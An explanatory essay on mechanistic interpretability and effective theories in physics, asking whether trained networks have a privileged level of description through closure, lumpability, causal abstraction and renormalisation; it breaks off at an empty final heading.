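# Do neural networks have a privileged level of description? Arguments from effective theories in physics

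## What would it mean for a neural network to have a privileged level of description?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can compute the network's output, but the arithmetic alone explains very little to a human reader. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how the insides of a trained network produce its behaviour) therefore describe networks in terms of neurons, features, circuits or algorithms. Each of these is a level of description, meaning a set of variables, with rules relating them, that people use to describe a system.

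Physicists have long described the same system at different levels. A gas consists of molecules, but engineers predict its behavior from its pressure and temperature without tracking individual molecules. For neural networks, the question is whether any higher level of description relates to the weights as thermodynamics relates to molecules, and whether one of these levels deserves to be called the right one.

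### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token the network keeps a list of $d$ numbers called the residual stream. Every layer changes this list in two steps. Attention heads move information between positions: each head computes how much weight a position should give to the other positions it can draw on, and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Both steps add to the stream and leave what was there in place, so for layer $\ell$

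$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, trace this picture to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). It is convenient because the stream at any depth is then a plain sum: the starting vector for the token, plus whatever the earlier components have added.

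The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are further learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one entry of the list $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$. After training, the weights are the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, including the values of the neurons.

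Even a toy version with two layers, a stream of 512 numbers and 2,048 neurons per layer has about 6.3 million weights, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Each layer has about 2.1 million weights in its two MLP matrices and about a million more in its attention heads.

### From the weights up to the training objective

If a text contains the sequence A B C and later A B again, many language models will predict C next. This behaviour has a description at every level.

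The weights are the lowest level of description and leave nothing out, but some of what they contain makes no difference to the network's behavior. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one can multiply the token vectors by an invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the next weights, and get a model that behaves identically but contains completely different numbers.

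Neurons are the next candidate. If a neuron is active exactly when the word "blue" appears, and changing its value pushes the output towards or away from blue things, we can fairly say it stands for blue. But many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no apparent connection.

That difficulty led researchers to features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and most researchers take it to be a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the activations at some point in the network. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They used the third, though they acknowledged that it was slightly circular.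 *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four different objects called features, including single neurons and the nodes of a circuit, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

The usual explanation for why features don't line up with neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that feature directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were constantly present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

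Researchers often use sparse autoencoders and transcoders to find features. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers train it to reproduce the activations at one place in the network, with a penalty for using many dictionary entries at once, and then examine the entries as candidate features. A transcoder has a similar form, but it predicts the output of a component, usually an MLP, from the component's input. Its features therefore describe the transformation that the component performs.

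A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out part of a computation. In the A B C case, the classic circuit consists of two attention heads. One copies information about each token into the next position. The other, an induction head, uses that information to find the position after the earlier B and raises the score of the token there. The algorithm can be stated without mentioning the heads: if the current token has occurred before, predict whatever came after it. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many interpretability researchers share the working assumptions that networks hold features in their activations, that layers combine these features in circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms people can to some degree understand.

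The function a network computes, which maps every possible text to a score for every possible next token, is a still more abstract level of description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that this mapping sufficiently describes what a model does, but examines circuits and representations because the mapping leaves out how the model does it. The most abstract level is the training objective, which for a language model is initially to predict the next token. Strictly, the objective describes the training problem rather than the resulting network, but it can still help explain the network's behaviour. Because text repeats itself, a network that copies earlier continuations will make fewer errors, so the objective partly explains copying without any examination of the network's internals.

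Much of the writing on these levels borrows a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982. Marr's computational level covers what a system does and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it works on, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation. Despite its name, the computational level leaves out how the computation is done. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026), a report on AI consciousness, illustrates the scheme with sorting. The task is to put a list of names in order, bubble sort and merge sort are two algorithms for it, and either can be carried out by Python on a laptop or by a person rearranging index cards. For networks, the function and the objective belong at the computational level and the copying rule at the algorithmic one. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025)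 puts neurons, circuits and the output of sparse autoencoders at the implementation level, and recommends starting from the training objective on the grounds that researchers understand it well.

Chandaria and colleagues also restate Marr's levels as coarse-grainings, which are maps that group many detailed states into one less detailed state. For example, all the arrangements of molecules that give a gas the same temperature and pressure count as one state of the gas. They concede that coarse-graining alone favours no particular set of levels, because one can always add another level between two existing ones. Something else has to make a level special, and the gas is the clearest example of what that could be.

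### How a few variables can describe a gas

Four litres of air at room conditions hold roughly $10^{23}$ molecules. If we treat each molecule as a point with three position and three velocity coordinates, a complete description takes about $6 \times 10^{23}$ numbers. Once the air in a closed container reaches equilibrium, thermodynamics describes it with just four: pressure $p$, volume $V$, temperature $T$ and the number of molecules $N$. For a dilute gas these obey $pV = Nk_BT$, where $k_B$ is a constant, so any three determine the fourth.

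Thermodynamics in this form covers gases at rest. For moving air, physicists use hydrodynamics, whose variables are the density, velocity and temperature at each point in space. The University of Cambridge's *Kinetic Theory* lecture notes derive the Navier–Stokes equation, the standard equation of fluid flow, from the mechanics of $10^{23}$ particles.

Hydrodynamics needs so few variables because a disturbed gas settles in stages. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, the fastest process is the collision of neighbouring molecules. After about one mean free time, the average time between a molecule's collisions, each small region has reached a local equilibrium. Collisions change the molecules' velocities but conserve their number, total momentum and total energy. A region retains only these totals from its earlier state, and they can change only through exchange with neighbouring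 regions, which takes much longer. The variables of hydrodynamics correspond to these slowly changing totals.

The fluid description holds only under certain conditions. *The Boltzmann Equation 2* (Dorfman, van Beijeren and Kirkpatrick, 2021) derives the fluid equations by assuming that the mean free path (the distance between collisions) is small compared with the container and that the gas is close to local equilibrium. A set of course notes, also called *Kinetic Theory*, states that there must be some size of fluid element $R$ that is much larger than both the spacing between molecules and the mean free path, but much smaller than the distance over which quantities such as temperature vary noticeably. In ordinary air the mean free path is around 70 nanometres, so such an $R$ is easy to find. In the thin gas of the upper atmosphere, or inside a shock wave, where density jumps within a few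 mean free paths, no such size exists and the fluid description fails. Physicists then use kinetic theory, which tracks how many molecules have each position and velocity.

Hydrodynamics is thus an effective theory, meaning it predicts chosen quantities in a stated range, to a stated accuracy, while leaving out finer detail. The range is part of the theory, and the more detailed theory underneath explains where that range ends.

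### Three things "privileged" can mean

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, observe that interpretability researchers typically begin from a "privileged explanatory object" such as the neuron or the circuit, and urge them to treat that choice as a hypothesis. Others are less guarded. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, simply calls the feature the fundamental unit of a network's representations. How strong a claim this is depends on what one takes "fundamental" or "privileged" to mean, and there are at least three possibilities. (A fourth usage is purely technical. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a "privileged basis" when something in the architecture, such as a ReLU acting on each neuron separately, marks out certain coordinate axes. That concerns directions within one space and has no bearing on which level is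 right.)

The weakest claim is that a level of description is useful for some purpose, as a pressure gauge on a tank is useful for warning that the tank might burst.

A stronger claim is that the level is closed, meaning that its variables predict their own later values as well as any finer description could. Pressure alone is not closed, because the same reading can come from a lot of cold gas or a little hot gas. As the tank settles to room temperature, the pressure rises if the gas started cold and falls if it started hot. The gas's initial pressure and temperature, its volume and the temperature of the room together determine the final pressure. Testing a trained network for closure is a separate problem.

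The strongest claim is uniqueness, that no other level has the same standing. People usually mean this when they speak of *the* right level, but the gas example shows that it does not follow from the other two claims. Hydrodynamics is useful and, within its range, closed, and so is thermodynamics. If the gas in one half of an insulated box expands into the other half, the starting values determine the final temperature and pressure, however the gas swirled in between. Neither theory has displaced the other. The full description by molecules is also closed, trivially, because the model contains nothing finer for it to leave out. An experimenter who showed that the features of some network form a closed level would therefore have learned something important about features, but could not conclude that neurons or algorithms were the wrong level.

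If there can be several good levels, it would help to know what separates them from arbitrary ones. Eleanor Knox, a philosopher of physics, takes up this problem in a chapter of *Levels of Explanation*, edited by Robertson and Wilson (2024). She objects that most levels are too easy to come by. Suppose a safety engineer wants to know whether the passengers will survive a car crash. The car's mass in grams is relevant, but it adds nothing once the engineer knows the mass to the nearest kilogram. In notation Knox takes from Katie Robertson, a small-scale fact $b$ bears on the outcome $A$, so that $P(A|b) > P(A)$, but a large-scale fact $B$ screens it off, so that $P(A|B \,\&\, b) = P(A|B)$. This condition is called autonomy and is closely related to closure. Rounding to the nearest kilogram satisfies it, even though nobody would call rounding a discovery about cars.

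Knox's remedy is to require novelty too, and she gives it a definite sense: a change of variables is novel when it brings out dependencies that the old variables hid. Picture two equal masses $m$ in a row, each tied to a wall by a spring of stiffness $k$ and to each other by a spring of stiffness $k'$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their displacements, the equation for each contains the other. Change to the sum $\eta_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $\eta_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and the equations come apart:

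$$m\ddot\eta_1 = -k\,\eta_1, \qquad m\ddot\eta_2 = -(k + 2k')\,\eta_2.$$

The compression of the middle spring depends only on $\eta_2$, a fact that the original variables obscured. Knox does not count this as a new level, because $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are sensitive to every detail of $x_1$ and $x_2$. A worthwhile level needs both novelty and autonomy. Phonons, the collective vibrations of a crystal, have both, and they persist through many kinds of changes to individual atoms.

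The example applies fairly directly to networks. A feature direction mixes the values of many neurons, just as $\eta_2$ mixes two displacements. By Knox's standard, the mixing gives a new level only if it exposes real dependencies and also holds up when lower-level details change. Her levels are also local. A textbook on the sun uses Newtonian gravity for the pull at its surface, fluid dynamics for the convection zone and nuclear physics for the core, and no single level describes the whole sun. Someone who accepts her account would expect a network to have several useful levels, perhaps different ones for different parts or behaviours.

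### Three arguments for a higher level

The argument from scale separation is modelled on the physics of gases. Scale separation is a gap between the sizes or speeds of two groups of processes that keeps the effect of one on the other small and bounded. In air, molecular collisions act in well under a nanosecond while a draught takes seconds to cross a room, so the fluid equations can leave out the molecules. If a trained network has a comparable gap, with a few combinations of activations responsible for most of the output and a great many responsible for very little, then a theory of the few should be accurate, and the gap shows which combinations to discard. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) develops this idea with tools from renormalisation, the physicists' method of repeated coarse-graining. It calls the coarse units "effective features" and aims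 to guarantee that, given the effective description, no disturbance confined to the discarded directions can change a chosen quantity by more than some $\varepsilon$.

Philosophers of mind supplied the argument from multiple realizability, the possibility that different lower-level arrangements can carry out the same higher-level property or process. Chandaria and colleagues associate its substantive version with Hilary Putnam (1967) and Jerry Fodor (1974), who held that very different physical systems could have the same mental state, so the state cannot be identified with any single physical kind. Similarly, two neural networks trained from different random starting weights may both come to follow the copying rule from the A B C example, even though their neurons need not correspond. An explanation in terms of one network's neurons then misses what the two have in common, and the algorithm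 looks like the better level. Chandaria and colleagues adopt a more modest sense for their own purposes, in which any coarse-graining involves multiple realizability because it groups many states into one. The argument for the algorithm needs more than this modest sense, because it depends on evidence that separately trained networks share the algorithm.

The remaining argument comes from minimal models, which are highly simplified models that explain because the details they omit can be shown not to matter. The philosopher Robert Batterman has written about such models in physics, and Knox cites his treatment of the rainbow as an example of the same kind of reasoning. Explanations of phase transitions such as boiling also work this way. Physicists let the number of particles go to infinity, and the result still holds for a real kettle because the exact number makes no difference once it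 is large. By the same reasoning, a toy network could explain a large one, and the level at which the two agree would be the level that matters for the behaviour in question. This argument requires showing that the omitted details are irrelevant, which Elhage and colleagues did not do for their toy networks. They concluded that superposition occurs in at least some regimes, and that it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

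## How can one test whether a level of description is closed?

Each of these arguments depends on showing that the details a level leaves out make no difference. The simplest test comes from the theory of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a system that moves at random among a set of states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state.

### Lumping states together

Suppose an observer groups the states of a chain into blocks and records only which block the system is in. The chain is lumpable if this record is itself a Markov chain, with the same probabilities wherever the system started. *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate* (2018) gives the standard test, which is necessary and sufficient: every state in a block must have the same total probability of moving to each other block. If $P(x,y)$ is the probability of moving from state $x$ to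 state $y$, then for any two states $x$ and $x'$ in block $A_i$, and any block $A_j$,

$$\sum_{y \in A_j} P(x,y) = \sum_{y \in A_j} P(x',y).$$

The shared value is the probability of moving from block $A_i$ to block $A_j$.

Suppose a system has four states in two blocks, $A = \{1,2\}$ and $B = \{3,4\}$. States 1 and 2 each move to $B$ with probability 0.3, and states 3 and 4 each move to $A$ with probability 0.2. The blocks form a Markov chain of their own, even if states 1 and 2 divide their 0.3 differently between states 3 and 4. If an observer knows only that the system is in $A$, the probability that it will be in $B$ is 0.3 after one step and $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.45$ after two, and learning the exact state would not change either probability.

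If state 2's probability of moving to $B$ is raised to 0.4, the prediction depends on which state inside $A$ the system is in. An observer who thinks it is in state 1 with probability $p$ should predict a move to $B$ with probability $0.4 - 0.1p$. The history of the blocks now helps with prediction too, because it gives evidence about which state the system is in. If the system enters $A$ through either state with equal probability and never moves directly between 1 and 2, its probability of leaving at the next step is 0.35 on arrival. After ten steps without leaving, that probability falls to about 0.32, because a system in state 2 would more often have left by then.

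Exact lumpability is rare. *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate* says one would have to be quite lucky to find it in a real Markov chain.

### Informational, causal and computational closure

Many systems are not Markov chains, and a level can be self-sufficient without being one. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defines three more general kinds of closure, using $X$ for the detailed process and $Z$ for the coarse-grained one.

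Informational closure concerns prediction, and is the sense in which thermodynamics is closed. $Z$ has it if, once an observer knows the past of $Z$, the past of $X$ supplies no further information about the future of $Z$:

$$I(X_{\text{past}};\, Z_{\text{future}} \mid Z_{\text{past}}) = 0.$$

The quantity $I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the altered four-state chain, $I$ isn't zero. If states 1 and 2 are equally likely, learning which one the system occupies gives roughly 0.008 bits of information about the next block.

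This definition is more permissive than lumpability because it lets predictions use the whole past of $Z$. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a system that cycles through $a, b, c, d$ and back to $a$, with $a$ and $b$ in one block and $c$ and $d$ in the other. The chain is not lumpable because the present block alone doesn't determine the next one. However, the level is informationally closed, since the present and previous blocks together determine the next.

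To test whether $Z$ is causally closed, one can compare two models of it. The first sorts all possible pasts of $X$ into classes, putting two pasts together if they give the same probabilities for every future of $Z$. Rosas and colleagues call these classes, with the transitions between them, the υ-machine of $Z$ (υ is the Greek letter upsilon). The second model, the ε-machine, sorts the pasts of $Z$ in the same way, using nothing from $X$. It is the simplest model that predicts $Z$ as well as $Z$'s own history allows. $Z$ is causally closed if the two machines are equivalent, which means that every distinction in $X$ that affects $Z$ is already visible in $Z$. The machines can be interpreted causally only if $X$ captures the whole system. Otherwise, they describe only the best available predictions.

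The coarse level $Z$ is computationally closed if merging states of the ε-machine of the detailed level $X$ can produce the ε-machine of $Z$. The theory of the coarse level is then a coarse-graining of the theory of the detailed one.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, although causal closure seems more demanding. They also prove that either one implies computational closure, provided that $Z$ depends only on the present state of $X$. The converse is false. In their counterexample, states 1 and 3 always lead to block $A = \{1,2\}$, states 2 and 4 always lead to block $B = \{3,4\}$, and the system lands on either state of the block with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of blocks looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Its ε-machine has a single state, which can always be obtained by merging all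 the states of the lower-level ε-machine, so the level is computationally closed. But it isn't informationally closed, because anyone who knows the exact state can predict the next block with certainty. Computational closure alone is weak evidence that the details don't matter.

One of their examples is a neural network. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory with $n$ neurons, each either on ($+1$) or off ($-1$). To store patterns $p^1, \dots, p^m$, its designer sets the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ to $w_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_\mu p^\mu_i p^\mu_j$. Let $Z^\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p^\mu_i X^i$ measure how closely the network's present state resembles pattern $\mu$. The total input to neuron $j$ is then

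$$h^j = \sum_i w_{ij} X^i = \sum_\mu p^\mu_j Z^\mu.$$

The input determines each neuron's probability of being on at the next step, so the $m$ resemblances predict their own future, and knowing the individual neurons' states does not improve the prediction. This network therefore has a provably closed level above its neurons, and the variables at that level are directions in activation space. The proof depends on the formula for the weights, but training a transformer produces no such formula. Estimating ε-machines from data instead is also difficult, and Rosas and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to applying their theory to large systems.

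### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers usually test levels of description by intervening on a network rather than by predicting its behavior. The theory behind this is causal abstraction, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. (This is Atticus Geiger, not Rosas's co-author Bernhard Geiger.) The paper points out that networks are unusually well suited to such experiments because researchers can measure and change every variable exactly, which nobody can do with weather or brains.

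The theory relates a low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, here the network, to a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$, a proposed algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates the network's values into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if, for every intervention $I$ that $\omega$ covers,

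$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}),$$

where $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values that a model settles on once someone has made the intervention. Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes, meaning that two routes through it reach the same result. One route intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the outcome. The other translates the intervention first and runs the algorithm. Lumpability has the same form, since running a lumpable chain and then lumping gives the same answer as lumping and then running.

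Geiger and colleagues reserve the term constructive abstraction for cases where each high-level variable corresponds to its own separate group of low-level variables, with some low-level variables possibly left out. One of their examples is a tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons,

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2),$$

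and its output is $\frac{1}{2}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3)$. They reduce it to a simple algorithm that checks whether $x_1 \geq x_2$, then outputs $x_1$ if so and $x_2$ if not. The algorithm certainly gives the right answer for every input. The harder question is whether the network works that way.

An interchange intervention can test this. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records some internal values. They then run it on another input, the base, with the recorded values in place of the ones it would have computed. They make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compare the outputs. For example, if the base is $(3, 5)$ and the source is $(9, 2)$, the experimenter replaces the base's values of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the neurons that supposedly hold the comparison, with the source's values, 7 and 0. On the base $y_3$ is 8, so the network now outputs $\frac{1}{2}(7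 + 0 + 8) = 7.5$. The algorithm outputs 3, because it uses the source's result, "the first number is larger", to choose between the base's numbers.

The comparison algorithm therefore fails as an exact abstraction once one intervenes on the hidden neurons, although Geiger and colleagues present it as one. It is exact only if interventions are limited to the inputs. A different algorithm remains exact when one intervenes on the hidden neurons. It computes the sum of the two numbers and the size of their difference, adds them and halves the result. With the sum from the base and the difference from the source, it gives $\frac{1}{2}(8 + 7) = 7.5$, which matches the network, as does its output for every other choice of base and source. Both algorithms compute the same function, so testing on ordinary inputs cannot distinguish them.

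Researchers rarely find an exact match in a large network, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes approximate abstraction as the realistic goal. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm produce the same output. It also notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to try, so experimenters have wide discretion in choosing them. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states the condition for all pairs of base and source inputs, but an experimenter can usually test only a sample.

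The choice of sample can decide the result even when the network stays the same. In the example, the comparison algorithm agrees with the network exactly when $x_1 - x_2$ is the same in the base and the source. If the first number is larger by one in every test input, the algorithm scores 100% even though it is wrong. If the numbers always differ by one but either is equally likely to be larger, it scores 50%. If the experimenter draws the numbers from a continuous range, it scores essentially zero.

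Features raise a further difficulty, because the experimenter can't swap a feature direction by swapping whole neurons. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to cover this case with distributed interchange interventions, in which the experimenter rotates the activations so that the direction of interest becomes a coordinate, swaps that coordinate and rotates back. Distributed alignment search learns a suitable rotation by optimising it on such swaps. A learned map can fit a hypothesis better than one fixed in advance, but the more flexible the map, the less a good fit proves. With enough flexibility, several incompatible algorithms can each fit the same network.

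### Many levels can be closed at once

*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review of emergent phenomena across the sciences, treats closure as what makes a level of nature well-defined. That seems right as a test of whether something is a level. But several levels can pass the test, as the gas example showed, and closure gives no way to choose among them.

The most detailed level is always closed, for the same trivial reason as the description of a gas by its molecules. The level that puts all the states in a single block is also always closed, because the system stays in that block with probability 1. Causal abstraction has similar extremes. A network is an exact abstraction of itself. Another exact abstraction of the network is a model with just an input and an output, which reproduces the network's behaviour but leaves out its internal structure.

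A system may have many closed levels. Four states can be grouped into blocks in 15 ways, and if the system jumps to any of the four with equal probability at every step, all 15 are lumpable. That system is just noise, but Rosas and colleagues describe a more interesting one, in which a walker moves at random around a network of points that form tightly connected communities. The walker's current community is enough to predict its next community. If we record only the community's size, so that two communities of twenty points count as one, the current size is also enough to predict the next size. Points, communities and sizes are therefore three nested closed levels of the same system.

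Rosas and colleagues discard some of the uninteresting levels by treating two coarse-grainings as equivalent if their ε-machines are equivalent. Pure noise, for example, has an ε-machine with one state, so it is equivalent to the level that puts every state in a single block. The remaining levels form a lattice, a branching hierarchy that runs from the full ε-machine of the detailed process to a machine with one state. Rosas and colleagues propose this whole lattice as the map of how the system is organised, which is a good reason to doubt that closure picks out one level.

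### Ranking levels by effective information

Erik Hoel, working with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, proposed a way to rank levels. Their theory of causal emergence, which Hoel introduced in 2013, scores a level by its effective information. An imaginary experimenter sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and measures how much the chosen state reveals about the next one:

$$\mathrm{EI} = H(\bar{P}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(P_i).$$

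Here $P_i$ is the list of next-state probabilities from state $i$, $\bar{P}$ is the average of these lists, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A level scores highly if each state leads to a predictable outcome and different states lead to different outcomes. If a coarse level scores higher than the detailed one, the system has causal emergence by the theory's definition.

*Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) illustrates this with eight states, grouping the first seven into one block and leaving the eighth in its own. Suppose that each of the seven leads to any of the seven with equal probability, while the eighth always leads to itself. At the detailed level, $\bar{P}$ gives every state a probability of $\frac{1}{8}$, so its entropy is 3 bits. The transition probabilities from each of the first seven states have an entropy of $\log_2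 7 \approx 2.81$ bits, and those from the eighth have zero. The average is 2.46 bits, so the effective information is 0.54 bits. At the coarse level each block always leads to itself, so the effective information is 1 bit, and the coarse level scores higher on Hoel's measure.

This result looks odd, because coarse-graining only throws information away. It arises because the imaginary experimenter chooses the eighth state one time in eight at the detailed level, but one time in two at the coarse level. If they kept the original weights of $\frac{7}{8}$ and $\frac{1}{8}$, the coarse level would score 0.54 bits, the same as the detailed level, so the whole gain in this example comes from changing the weights. A defender can reply that the measure is meant to describe the mechanism, not how often its states occur, which is how *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) characterises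 it. Still, the ranking depends on a convention about interventions, and someone who rejects the convention has no reason to accept the ranking.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, collects other objections. The philosopher Dewhurst argued that the theory is epistemological rather than metaphysical. On his reading, a high score shows that a coarse level gives a more informative causal explanation, not that it has causal powers of its own. That would still be useful to interpretability researchers, who mostly want good explanations. A more damaging objection here is that the theory puts too few constraints on coarse-grainings. For some that it allows, evolving the coarse states gives a different result from evolving the detailed states and then coarse-graining. Those coarse-grainings aren't closed, so a good score can't replace a closure test. *Generalized Emergence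 through Coarse-Graining* reports that later work added a different kind of constraint, requiring the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

The measure is also hard to apply to large networks. Researchers must either choose a coarse-graining beforehand or search for the one that scores highest, and *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* acknowledges that the search is computationally demanding. For a network with millions of weights, the search would be infeasible without strong assumptions about where to look.

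### How much error is acceptable?

Real levels are rarely closed exactly. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) defines a weaker condition, in which a chain is ε-lumpable if, for any two states in the same block, the total probabilities of moving to any given block differ by at most a small number ε (unrelated to ε-machines). The altered four-state chain is ε-lumpable for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) instead compares the original chain with one rebuilt from its blocks, and measures the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate, an information measure. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) uses a related condition on the probabilities of entering each state, and shows how to choose ε to guarantee a given error bound in advance.

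Whether an error of 0.1 is small depends first on what one wants to predict. Suppose again that the system enters $A$ through states 1 and 2 equally often and never moves directly between them. A two-block chain that leaves $A$ with probability 0.343 gives exactly the right long-run share of time in $A$, about 37%. But its probability of leaving $A$ on the next step is wrong by 0.043 if the system is in state 1 and by 0.057 if it is in state 2.

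Whether a description looks closed also depends on which states occur. If the system starts in state 1 and only ever enters $A$ through state 1, it never visits state 2, and the current block predicts future blocks perfectly. The flaw is still in the transition probabilities, and it will show up as soon as something puts the system in state 2. For the same reason, a description of a neural network can look closed on the inputs that researchers tried but fail on others.

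Geiger and colleagues build these choices into their definition of approximate abstraction, which requires a researcher to supply a measure of similarity between outcomes, a probability distribution over interventions, a statistic such as the average, and a cutoff. The statistic deserves more attention than it usually gets. A feature-level description that matches a network on 99% of interchange interventions might make small, rare errors on almost every kind of input, or it might be wrong every time on one unusual kind. Interference between features in superposition could produce either pattern. An average can't distinguish them, which is why Beckers and colleagues, in earlier work on approximate causal abstraction, used the maximum error instead. The average is probably fine for someone who wants to know roughly how a model handles grammar, but the unusual inputs may be the only ones that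 matter to someone who wants to know whether it will ever carry out a dangerous instruction.

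## Is there a separation of scales inside a trained network?

Interpretability researchers usually have to test a coarse description to find out how wrong it is. Physicists can often estimate the error in advance because many physical systems show decoupling, which means that high-energy processes affect low-energy ones only through terms proportional to a power of some small ratio.

The decay of a neutron is a good example. It involves a W boson, a particle with a mass of about 80 GeV (physicists measure mass and energy in the same units), but the energy $q$ that changes hands in the decay is only about 0.001 GeV. The boson enters the calculation through the factor

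$$\frac{1}{M^2 - q^2} = \frac{1}{M^2}\left(1 + \frac{q^2}{M^2} + \dots\right),$$

where $M$ is its mass. The second term in the brackets is roughly $10^{-10}$, so a theory that leaves out the boson and keeps only the constant $1/M^2$ loses almost nothing. Enrico Fermi wrote down a theory of this kind in the 1930s, decades before anyone detected the boson. The same ratio shows where his theory stops working. In a collider that reaches energies near 80 GeV, the terms no longer shrink.

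This argument requires a way to order processes, here by energy, and a wide gap in that ordering. It also relies on locality, meaning that things interact directly only with other things nearby. The W boson's influence reaches only about $10^{-18}$ metres, so Fermi could treat the particles as meeting at a single point.

### One step of renormalisation

Where there is no gap between scales, physicists can use renormalisation to remove detail a little at a time. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, by Lauren Greenspan, David Berman and colleagues, divides each renormalisation step into two operations. Coarse-graining averages out the finest detail, and rescaling re-expresses what remains so that the theory still gives the right large-scale measurements.

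Suppose we have a long row of independent random numbers from the same distribution. We coarse-grain by replacing each neighbouring pair with its sum, then rescale by dividing every sum by $\sqrt{2}$, which keeps the variance constant. Each step multiplies the mean by $\sqrt{2}$, divides the skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) by $\sqrt{2}$, and halves the excess kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve). After ten steps, each number combines 1,024 of the originals. The mean is 32 times larger, the skewness is 32 times smaller, and the excess kurtosis is about a thousand times smaller.

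Parameters that grow under repeated steps are relevant, those that shrink are irrelevant, and those that stay the same are marginal. In this example the mean is relevant, the variance is marginal, and the skewness and kurtosis are irrelevant. If the mean is zero, the distribution approaches a Gaussian, which physicists call a fixed point because further steps leave it unchanged. Many different starting distributions lead to the same fixed point, which is a simple case of universality.

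Even in physics, finding a good level of description for a system with interacting parts depends on coarse-graining it the right way. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each influence their neighbours. If a physicist removes some of the magnets, the remaining ones have an exact description, but it includes interactions between distant magnets. Deleting those interactions makes the description local again but no longer exact.

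### What could play these parts in a network?

Neurons in an MLP layer have no positions. Shuffling them, along with their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. An ordering by distance therefore has to come from something other than their place in the layer.

*Renormalization Redux*, a post about applying field theory to interpretability, counts at least three competing scales: the network's width, its depth, and a characteristic scale of the data. It leaves open what "local" means for a network, and whether networks have a natural cutoff like the atomic spacing in a crystal. Greenspan and colleagues add more candidates, including the context length of a language model and the noise level in a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. They treat width as a control parameter that helps determine what regime a network is in, rather than a direction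 along which to coarse-grain. This distinction matters because the most fully developed effective theory of deep networks is an expansion in width.

### The expansion in depth over width

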